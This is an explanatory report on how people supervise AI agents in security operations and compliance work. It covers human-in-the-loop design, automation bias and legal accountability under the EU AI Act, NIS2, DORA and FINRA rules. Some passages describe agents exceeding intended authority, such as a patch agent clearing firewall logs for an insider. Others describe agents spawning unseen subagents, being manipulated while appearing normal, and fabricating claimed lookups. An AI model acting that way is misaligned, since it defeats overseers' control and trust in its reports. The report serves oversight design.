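# Human supervision of AI agents in compliance and cyber defence: duties, competence and review

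## What the agents do and where a person comes in

Human supervision of AI agents means that people direct, check and, where necessary, stop software that acts on an organisation's behalf. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot can give an opinion on a suspicious email, while an agent built on the same model can open the email, follow its links inside an isolated machine, search the company's logs for other recipients and close the case. Organisations use such agents to defend their networks and to check their own compliance with the law and internal rules, but people remain answerable for the results.

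The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The tools matter most to a supervisor because their permissions limit the damage an agent can do. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an agent that installs security patches can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

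Besides patching, many of the other jobs that agents do in cyber defence belong to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Agents there triage alerts, which means separating those that need investigation from those that can be closed. They investigate suspicious machines and accounts by gathering the relevant logs and records. They can also contain an intrusion, for instance by disabling a stolen account before the attacker gets further.

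In governance work the agents mostly read and write. They test controls (internal rules and checks meant to prevent errors and fraud), review contracts, and draft policies, audit papers and reports to regulators. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, a 2026 survey, describes one system that drafts the investigative narratives used in anti-money-laundering work and another that works through credit-card fraud cases in about seven steps each. The developers of the card-fraud system evaluated it on 500 investigations, mainly for whether it recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently. They did not test whether a fraudster could fool it.

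It is hard to quantify how widely organisations use agents in late 2026. The five countries' agencies write that agents "increasingly operate" in critical infrastructure and defence, but give no count. The evidence from audit is somewhat mixed. In March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, announced guidance for audit firms in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, and described firms as adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace". But its director of regulatory standards, quoted in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*, said that "agentic AI is expected to follow". Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) names PwC and Deloitte among the firms already adopting agents, for tasks such as analysing financial statements. Most likely, the largest audit firms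 have started using agents and many others have not.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) built an agent inside one large university's security operations centre and made it optional for experienced analysts. The analysts used it on 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, during the summer of 2026.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must direct, approve or review an output or action before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the work waits in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

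One product can contain both arrangements, often a few clicks apart, so it helps to follow a single case and ask at each step what would happen if no person acted.

### One phishing report from start to finish

An employee receives an email asking her to confirm her password on a linked page. She suspects phishing, an attempt to trick people into giving up credentials or opening malicious files, and presses the Report button in Outlook. Her company uses Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, and Microsoft reports better accuracy and efficiency with the agent in controlled evaluations.

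Before the agent handles any alerts, an administrator chooses which kinds it will handle and gives it an identity and permissions. Microsoft advises granting only the permissions the job requires. It also tells customers to make sure that the staff who monitor the agent have permissions at least as broad as the agent's own, so that they can oversee everything it does.

The employee's report creates an alert, which starts the agent without human approval. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can find it. It then examines the email's text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, analyses screenshots, and compares its findings with threat intelligence and the organisation's other security data. Microsoft expects this list of checks to keep changing.

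If the agent then classifies the email as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate. If it classifies the email as harmless, it closes the alert without needing a person's approval. In both cases it records the reasons for its verdict and a diagram of the steps it took. An analyst can review these and change the verdict. She can also turn her correction into a "lesson", preview how the agent has interpreted it, and then have the agent apply it to similar emails. A security administrator can later reject the lesson, and can also pause the agent.

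Removing the email from mailboxes is a separate job. The same alert starts what Microsoft calls an investigation playbook, a set routine that looks for similar messages and checks whether anyone clicked the link. The routine may recommend deleting the whole group of messages or turning off mail forwarding to outside addresses. By default, neither happens unless a member of the security team approves it.

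Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains that administrators can waive that approval for groups of messages that share a malicious file or link. Groups of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval. Staff can move wrongly deleted messages back if the mailbox's retention settings have kept them.

The default puts a human in the loop for deleting an email and on the loop for closing a report as harmless. This is odd because a wrongly deleted email has a good chance of being discovered, since somebody may miss it and complain. If the agent wrongly closes a report of a phishing email, nobody complains, and unless an analyst looks back through the closed reports, the first sign of the mistake may be the attack.

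The university SOC divides the work differently. Its agent has read-only tools and drafts a report, and an analyst closes every ticket and signs for it. According to Banstola and colleagues, a bad run wastes an investigation. The drawback is that every ticket still needs a person. The three analysts who used the agent most had median closing times of roughly 8, 10 and 21 minutes per ticket, including interruptions.

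### One compliance check from start to finish

Detailed accounts of agents doing compliance work are rarer. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) gives a useful one, describing each stage of an audit of the public websites of Germany's statutory health insurers. The stages run in a fixed order, so the system has less freedom than a full agent, but a person comes in at much the same points.

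People first write the instructions for the review and choose the background knowledge to go with them. A cheap language model then sorts the pages, setting aside those that look unimportant. A language model reviews the rest more closely and produces a structured record of each possible problem. Ordinary program code then removes or downgrades any record that lacks a minimum of evidence. The remaining records may go into overall counts, but a person has to adjudicate a case before anyone makes a public claim about a particular page or insurer. That person checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument, with a specialist's help where needed. Because each stage leaves its own output, a supervisor could also inspect or halt the work between stages.

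The human check here protects well against false accusations because nothing about a named insurer goes out without it. It is less useful for pages that the cheap model set aside at the start, because those reach the adjudicator only if someone goes back and retrieves them.

A test of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment above a certain limit, would work similarly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes a division of labour for audits that would suit such a test, in which ordinary software extracts the records, the agent sorts them and drafts findings but cannot alter the records, and a human signs off. The reviewer, the person assigned to check the agent's output, should read the records cited in the draft and not rely on the agent's summary.

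Even then, the reviewer must judge whether the control is well designed, which the records cannot settle. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs of approvals and other key steps, warns that an organisation can faithfully document a badly designed control. For example, every large payment may have its second approval while someone splits a fraudulent one into pieces that fall below the limit. An agent that tests only whether staff followed the rule would report no exceptions.

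### Why most alerts are false

Two kinds of mistake are central to both walk-throughs. A false positive is a harmless event mistaken for an attack or a rule breach. A false negative is a real attack or breach mistaken for a harmless event. The number of each that a reviewer sees depends on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, the share of all events that really are attacks. People tend to forget the base rate, which in security is usually tiny.

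A classic example comes from Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which describes a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand would still raise about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones, so each alarm would have about a 2% chance of being real.

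The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Writing I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

With P(I) at two in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, P(A | not I). Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only one harmless event in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. Catching more intrusions helps far less. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that finds only 70% of intrusions still produces alarms that are 58% real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a queue of mostly false alarms, which is a large part of the case for handing triage to an agent.

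An agent's mistakes are hard to find when most of the reports it reviews are false alarms. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's estimate that 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to confirm this for a single email. An agent that closed every report unread would therefore be right 90% of the time but miss every attack.

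Suppose, with invented figures that are generous to the agent, that a better agent handles 1,000 reported emails, of which 100 are real attacks. It recognises 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless emails. It closes the remaining 860 reports, of which five, or one in 172, are attacks. At half an hour per report, a reviewer would need 86 hours to read 172 closed reports and would find one missed attack on average.

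Base rates also vary from place to place, and people often know them without having recorded them. At the university SOC, the agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single signature for a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Such a tunnel might deserve a closer look in many companies, but it is ordinary on a network full of students' own machines. Banstola and colleagues point out that none of the tools available to the agent contained that information.

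### Automation bias

A person who knows all this can still fail to check because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking independently. Following the aid's wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an analyst approves the deletion of a supplier's genuine invoice because the system recommended it. Missing something the aid did not flag is an error of omission. For example, an analyst whose job includes spot checks might pass over a closed report because the agent marked it harmless.

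The standard account of what causes automation bias is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature that gives attention the central role. Complacency, a closely related problem, arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, conditions much like those of a shift in a security operations centre (SOC). Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it.

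Their evidence predates language models, which may make matters worse by giving fluent reasons for their verdicts. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite later experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, or acceptance of wrong output that a competent check would have exposed. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

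Liu and Gao's own experiment bears on whether another AI system could do the checking instead of a person. They asked language models in eleven configurations to audit computer code for security flaws, and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. When a note falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the models looked for the check and found it. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step worked better, recovering 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant.

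## Who is answerable when an agent gets it wrong

An agent cannot pay a fine, lose a licence or appear before a regulator, so a person or organisation has to answer for its mistakes. Suppose an agent closes a report of a phishing email that turns out to have let an attacker in. Those answerable could be the company that sold the agent, the company that used it, the directors who approved its use, the administrator who set its permissions, or the analyst who could have reopened the report and didn't. The analyst is the easiest to blame, but she may also have been the least able to catch the mistake, because automation bias makes even competent people less attentive.

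The law puts the main duty on the organisation that uses the agent and on the people who run that organisation. It refers to individual reviewers largely to require their employers to equip them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed official rules on human oversight, including what a supervisor needs from each company involved. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the phishing example, Microsoft is the provider and the employee's company is the deployer. The oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that probably excludes most security tools.

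Article 14 is about the provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both, and they must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

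- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An agent is harder to stop safely than a conveyor belt. An agent containing an intrusion may have disabled two of five stolen accounts when someone presses the stop button. Stopping there leaves the attacker with three accounts, but letting the agent finish may lock out the payroll team if it is wrong about which accounts were stolen. The two companies would need to work out in advance what "safe" means for each kind of action.

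The clause on automation bias only requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, and awareness is only a modest remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers. The uneven division matters because the deployer controls many of the conditions that make an analyst over-rely on an agent, such as the number of alerts she has to clear in a shift, and the provider may never learn about those conditions.

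Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A natural person is a human being, so a department or a second AI system does not qualify.

The article does not define the other terms, but a security team could sensibly read them as follows. Competence must at least mean that the person can tell a wrong verdict from a right one, which for a phishing report involves reading the message's technical headers and the relevant logs. Training should cover the known weaknesses of the particular agent, since it will make different mistakes from a junior analyst. Authority means that the person can reopen a case or pause the agent without having to persuade a manager whose targets depend on keeping it running. Microsoft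 advises giving the agent's monitors permissions at least as broad as its own, which covers the technical side of that authority. Support is mostly time, so an analyst who has only forty seconds per case lacks it even if she is well trained and has full permissions.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with their own sector's governance rules. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the deployer is a company, the fine falls on the company and not its analyst.

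These two articles require a second human check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

### Whether the Act reaches cyber defence

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Only one of the Act's duties towards the people who supervise these tools already applies regardless of risk,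 a mild obligation to support staff's AI literacy.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent may not stay exempt for long. Microsoft expects its phishing agent's checks to keep changing, and a series of updates could eventually amount to a significant design change.

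The bigger obstacle is scope, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not cyber defence. The nearest entry covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, largely excludes cyber defence from that entry. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

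The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission does not classify this tool as high-risk, noting that it works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. It does classify a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk.

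That tool only detects and alerts, but an electricity company might let an agent isolate infected machines, one of which might control a substation. The agent's purpose would still be only cybersecurity, so recital 55 supports leaving it out. But a recital cannot override the articles of a law, and a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 6 classes AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The company could reply that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components, and that this agent was not. I expect that reply to succeed in most cases, but I am less confident the closer an agent gets to physical equipment.

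The other examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) do little to clear this up. An anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Many real tools would fit both descriptions. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

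Annex I leaves slightly more room to treat cybersecurity AI as high-risk. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the draft guidance on regulated products names cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, warns that a system outside the critical infrastructure entry could still be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, and mentions civil aviation and rail. In those two sectors, though, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to sectoral law, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly. A company's alert-triage agent is also seldom part of a regulated product.

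Compliance teams have more reason to look at the entry on employment. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, it includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. It could therefore cover an agent that scores employees on how riskily they handle data, even if the security team bought it. Human review alone would not take such an agent out of the category. It matters only as evidence that the agent's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work that a person has already done. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* reports an exception for monitoring that other laws require, such as logging transactions under market-abuse rules. The credit-scoring entry has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

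Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will probably never bind companies that use agents for phishing triage, log investigation, control testing or audit drafting. A deployer that relies on this should put its reasoning in writing. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most teams have opinions about whether their systems are high-risk but few have an approved decision.

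### Duties that apply whatever the tool

Other laws apply to these agents without mentioning them, because they regulate the work and not the technology. In the EU, the most important for cyber defence is NIS2, a 2022 directive that covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. Its members must also take training. The measures include incident handling, which is the main work of a security operations centre. A board that lets an agent close alerts has changed how the organisation handles incidents, even if nobody described the decision to it that way.

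Under NIS2, if other enforcement fails against an organisation in the "essential" tier, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive performing managerial functions. Because NIS2 is a directive, it takes effect through each country's own legislation, so a director's personal exposure depends on where the organisation is established.

Since January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU have instead followed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for technology risk. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for managing that risk. The body must set clear roles for every technology function, approve the policy on outside technology suppliers and keep its own knowledge up to date. The firm must also create a role to monitor its arrangements with those suppliers or make a member of senior management responsible for overseeing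 the related risk. A firm that buys an agent from a software company remains fully responsible for its obligations under DORA, even when the supplier does the work.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, reaches a similar result through its supervision rule. Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules, and final responsibility stays with the firm. The rule is also unusually specific about individuals, requiring the firm to designate qualified principals with authority over each type of business and to assign every registered employee to a named supervisor.

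An AI agent is not a registered employee, so nothing in the rule automatically gives it a supervisor. FINRA explains in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that relies on such tools in its supervisory system "may consider" their integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider supervision specific to each agent, including what the agent can access, how to track its actions and where to put a human in the loop, but it leaves those decisions to the firms.

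Later in 2026 Greg Ruppert, the FINRA executive who helps lead its work on generative AI, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* what FINRA's staff had heard from firms starting to use agents. He sorts the agents into six types, including fraud-detection agents and surveillance agents that watch for market manipulation, insider trading and money laundering. The surveillance agents operate with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert also points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. The post leaves firms' existing duties unchanged.

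Surveillance agents help a firm supervise its traders, so they are part of the system that Rule 3110 requires to be reasonably designed. If an agent stops flagging a type of insider trading and nobody notices, the firm may have to explain both the trading and its failure to supervise the system adequately.

In audit, too, the human auditor remains accountable for work that an agent helped to produce. Under none of these regimes can a person or firm avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. The regimes are much less clear about how much checking is enough, so a firm may learn what "reasonably designed" meant only after something has gone wrong.

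### An error that no single agent made

All of these arrangements are harder to apply when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of approving payments, where one agent plans, one retrieves information and one carries out the plan. If the outcome is wrong, it is difficult to determine which component or design choice was responsible, because each agent made only part of the decision.

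The agencies leave the scenario abstract, so the details here are invented. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails a company new bank details. The planning agent breaks the job of paying this month's invoices into steps and requests each supplier's current details. The retrieval agent finds one set for this supplier in the official register and a newer one in the email, and returns the newer one. The execution agent confirms that the amount matches the invoice and is below its spending limit, then pays the fraudster.

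An investigator could fault the planning agent for not requesting confirmed details, the retrieval agent for relying on an email, the execution agent for checking the amount but not the account, or whoever connected the three without a check in between. If any one of these had been different, the money would not have moved. There was therefore no single cause for even perfect records to identify.

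In practice, records will be imperfect. The agencies warn that logs may be fragmented, and that an agent may start extra tasks or create further agents unseen by its operator (the person or team that runs it day to day). The same instructions can also produce different actions on different runs, so repeating the task may not reproduce the error. If an attacker has manipulated a trusted agent, the audit trail will show that agent acting under its own valid identity, so its activity will look normal.

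Someone can still be answerable for an error before its cause is known. If a patient receives the wrong drug, the hospital is answerable even before anyone works out which of three handovers went wrong, because its responsibility was settled before the patient arrived. The agencies similarly advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They also want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

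Some of their technical advice also makes the causal question easier to answer. Each agent should have its own identity and a bounded role, a unified log should record what the agents pass to one another, and an agent should not be able to delegate work without a record and an expiry time. In the payment case, these measures would at least show that the new account number entered through the retrieval agent and that no one confirmed it afterwards.

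### Putting the assignment in writing

A written assignment for the payment agents might divide the duty among four people or teams. The system owner in this example is the manager responsible for the agents' design and permissions.

| Role | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | Whether to use agents for payments, how much risk to accept, how many staff to provide | Unsuitable uses, and too few people for the promised checks |
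| System owner | What each agent may do, and which actions wait for a person | A design that can pay an unconfirmed account |
| Operator | When to pause or correct the agents | Leaving them running after signs of a fault |
| Reviewer | Whether to approve the payment in front of her | Skipping a check that the assignment requires |

In the story as told, the system owner is answerable first, because the design let a changed account number through without independent confirmation. But if the procedure told a reviewer to telephone the supplier on a known number and she didn't, she is answerable for not calling. If the agents had accepted two other suspicious changes that week and the operator had seen the warnings, much of the responsibility moves to the operator. And if the reviewer didn't call because she had 300 payments to approve before lunch, the senior manager has to explain why she had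 so many.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a useful official guide to dividing responsibility. It interprets a code for providers of the general-purpose AI models that pose the most serious risks. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Although it is meant for model developers rather than companies that use agents, the first three responsibilities correspond fairly well to those of the senior manager, system owner and operator.

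Assurance is missing from the table. Someone outside the process, probably internal audit, needs to check whether the reviews work. The reviewer can't do this, because she checks individual payments and is part of the process. The code also requires providers to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A deployer could usefully copy that requirement, because a reviewer can confirm very little without access to the supplier register.

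An organisation can assign responsibility on paper without giving the person the means to exercise it. The IAPP article on evidence gaps observes that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the reviewer can block a payment, how long she has for each one, what she must look at before approving it, or who takes over from her overnight. A security operations centre that runs around the clock needs to specify who takes over on every shift.

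### The moral crumple zone

A darker view is that naming a human supervisor mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the blame falls on an operator who had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the institutions behind it.

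One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the control-room operators. They had believed that a relief valve was closed because an indicator light suggested it was, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve had stuck open. Another case is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots abruptly had to take over in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them the hardest part of the job and little chance to practise flying by hand at high altitude.

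An analyst who oversees a triage agent could easily end up in the same position. In the earlier invented example, an agent closed 860 phishing reports as harmless, five of them wrongly. Reading them all at half an hour each would take 430 hours. A company that makes one analyst "responsible for the accuracy of closed reports" has given her a job she cannot do, and it has someone to blame when the agent makes a mistake.

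In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in public decisions and compared them with the evidence on how people use such tools. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Green concluded that the policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for them. Green instead proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, with public review before adoption.

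Some practitioners share the worry. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and that oversight brings a whole set of new problems.

Reviewers should still be answerable for something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A laboratory task is very different from a night shift in a security operations centre, but the finding suggests that some personal responsibility makes people check more carefully, provided they have something to check and the means to check it.

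Regulators have implicitly answered Elish in how they wrote the rules. Under Article 26, a deployer that assigns oversight to someone without competence, authority or support is itself in breach, so the reviewer's lack of control counts against her employer. NIS2 and DORA place responsibility first on the management body, and FINRA's rule leaves final responsibility with the firm. I think this is a good answer to the narrow question of whom a regulator can pursue, because a company could not satisfy any of these regimes by blaming an analyst who clicked "approve".

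The law does less to protect the analyst herself. The article that would entitle her to proper authority and support probably does not cover the tool she uses, and does not apply to anyone before December 2027. The management duties in NIS2 and DORA identify whom the authorities should hold responsible, but they do not stop a company from dismissing her after an incident. Her protection against dismissal depends on employment law and the terms of her written assignment, so she has good reason to read the assignment before accepting the role.

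Green's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what people are able to do. A deployer could comply fully with Article 26 by assigning a competent, trained and well-supported reviewer who still misses most of the agent's mistakes. The article does not require the deployer to check for this. The deployer could do so with fairly little effort, by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

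## What a supervisor needs to know

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires competent overseers but does not specify what they must be competent at. A supervisor needs to know the subject, the agent's typical errors and the organisation's systems. That knowledge helps only if the supervisor also has the authority and time to refuse the agent's proposals.

### One alert at two in the morning

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern of a theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

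Suppose the company fixes this by instructing its agent to treat night-time transfers from the database server to a certain cloud provider as backups. The rest of the example is invented. Months later, at 2:10 a.m., the server sends 60 gigabytes to that provider, but to a storage address the company has never used. An attacker is copying the customer database. The agent recommends closing the alert as harmless, and a reviewer has to decide whether to agree. The agent's reasons are that the provider is reputable, the volume is normal and the transfer matches the backup schedule.

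A supervisor who doesn't know the subject will find a reputable storage provider reassuring. A competent analyst knows that anyone with a credit card can rent storage from one, so the exact address matters more than the provider. A good test of a supervisor's knowledge is whether she could reach the right verdict from the raw alert and the logs, without the agent's report. She may take much longer than the agent, but if she couldn't do it at all, her approval doesn't check the agent's work.

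Some of what a supervisor needs to know is a matter of judgement. When Banstola and colleagues tested their agent in a university security operations centre, the agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. Five of these disagreements were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched an attack pattern. The researchers thought those five cases could be decided either way.

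Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. This seems to conflict with the common view that the tools help junior staff most. The two claims could both be true, since junior analysts benefit most when the model is right but are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

The claim that the transfer matches the backup schedule may mislead even a reviewer who knows networks well. She assumes the agent looked up the schedule, as a colleague making that claim would have. But language models sometimes produce details that none of their tools returned. A reviewer familiar with this problem would search the record of the agent's steps, find no query to the backup system, and keep the alert open.

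The university's agent made a similar mistake. It named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. On another ticket, the alert linked to a page about known malware as background reading, and the agent reported the malware as though it were on the machine. Incorrect tool calls were obvious from the record, but the invented address looked like any other finding.

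Published research is little help in estimating how often AI systems fabricate output. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than twenty of which named fabrication as a concern. It found only one system for gathering intelligence from public sources with a measured overall fabrication rate, which was 4% under favourable conditions.

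Exam scores are a poor guide to how well an agent does real security work. In one comparison covered by the survey, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, against 72% for human experts. In another, which followed the stages of real threat-intelligence work, no model produced profiles of complex attackers that analysts would accept. Today's models are much stronger, but a SOC would still learn more from a list of the mistakes its agent has made on its own alerts than from exam scores.

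Asking a second agent to check the first may not help either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs and that agents working together can reinforce each other's errors. A second agent with the same instruction about backups would probably close the alert too.

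Now suppose that the reviewer understands both networks and agents but joined the company last week. She cannot tell whether the storage address is unusual, because every address is unfamiliar to her. A colleague who has been there for a year knows that the night's backup finished at one o'clock and went somewhere else. The university's analysts used this kind of knowledge when they recognised students' Cloudflare tunnels as ordinary. On 12 tickets they also filled in details that the agent's tools had failed to find, such as whose device was involved.

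Local knowledge is harder to get for reviewers at an outside firm that watches many customers' networks. It also goes out of date. If the IT department moves the backups to two o'clock without telling the SOC, even the experienced colleague will be wrong.

Even a reviewer who knows all of this may close the alert. To stop the theft, she must cut a working database off from the internet, and if only the head of infrastructure can authorise that, she has to wake him over an unfamiliar address. She also has forty more reports to clear before six. Closing the alert takes one click, while keeping it open means starting an investigation and explaining why.

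The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed listed time pressure, fatigue and habit among the causes of over-reliance. The manager with the backup problem warned that people who find a model reliable will skip one review because it is easier, then the next, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

A team can share some of this knowledge. The reviewer doesn't need to know the backup schedule if she knows who does, can reach that person at night, and can keep the alert open in the meantime. Subject knowledge is harder to share, because without it she wouldn't realise she needed to ask.

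### What the official sources ask for

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, applies even to the security tools that Articles 14 and 26 probably do not cover. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

The article originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment kept a duty but weakened it. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

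*AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the current wording of the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must take into account their staff's existing knowledge and experience, the setting in which staff will use the system, and the people it will affect. The duty also covers others who operate the system on the organisation's behalf, so a company that outsources its SOC must consider the contractor's analysts.

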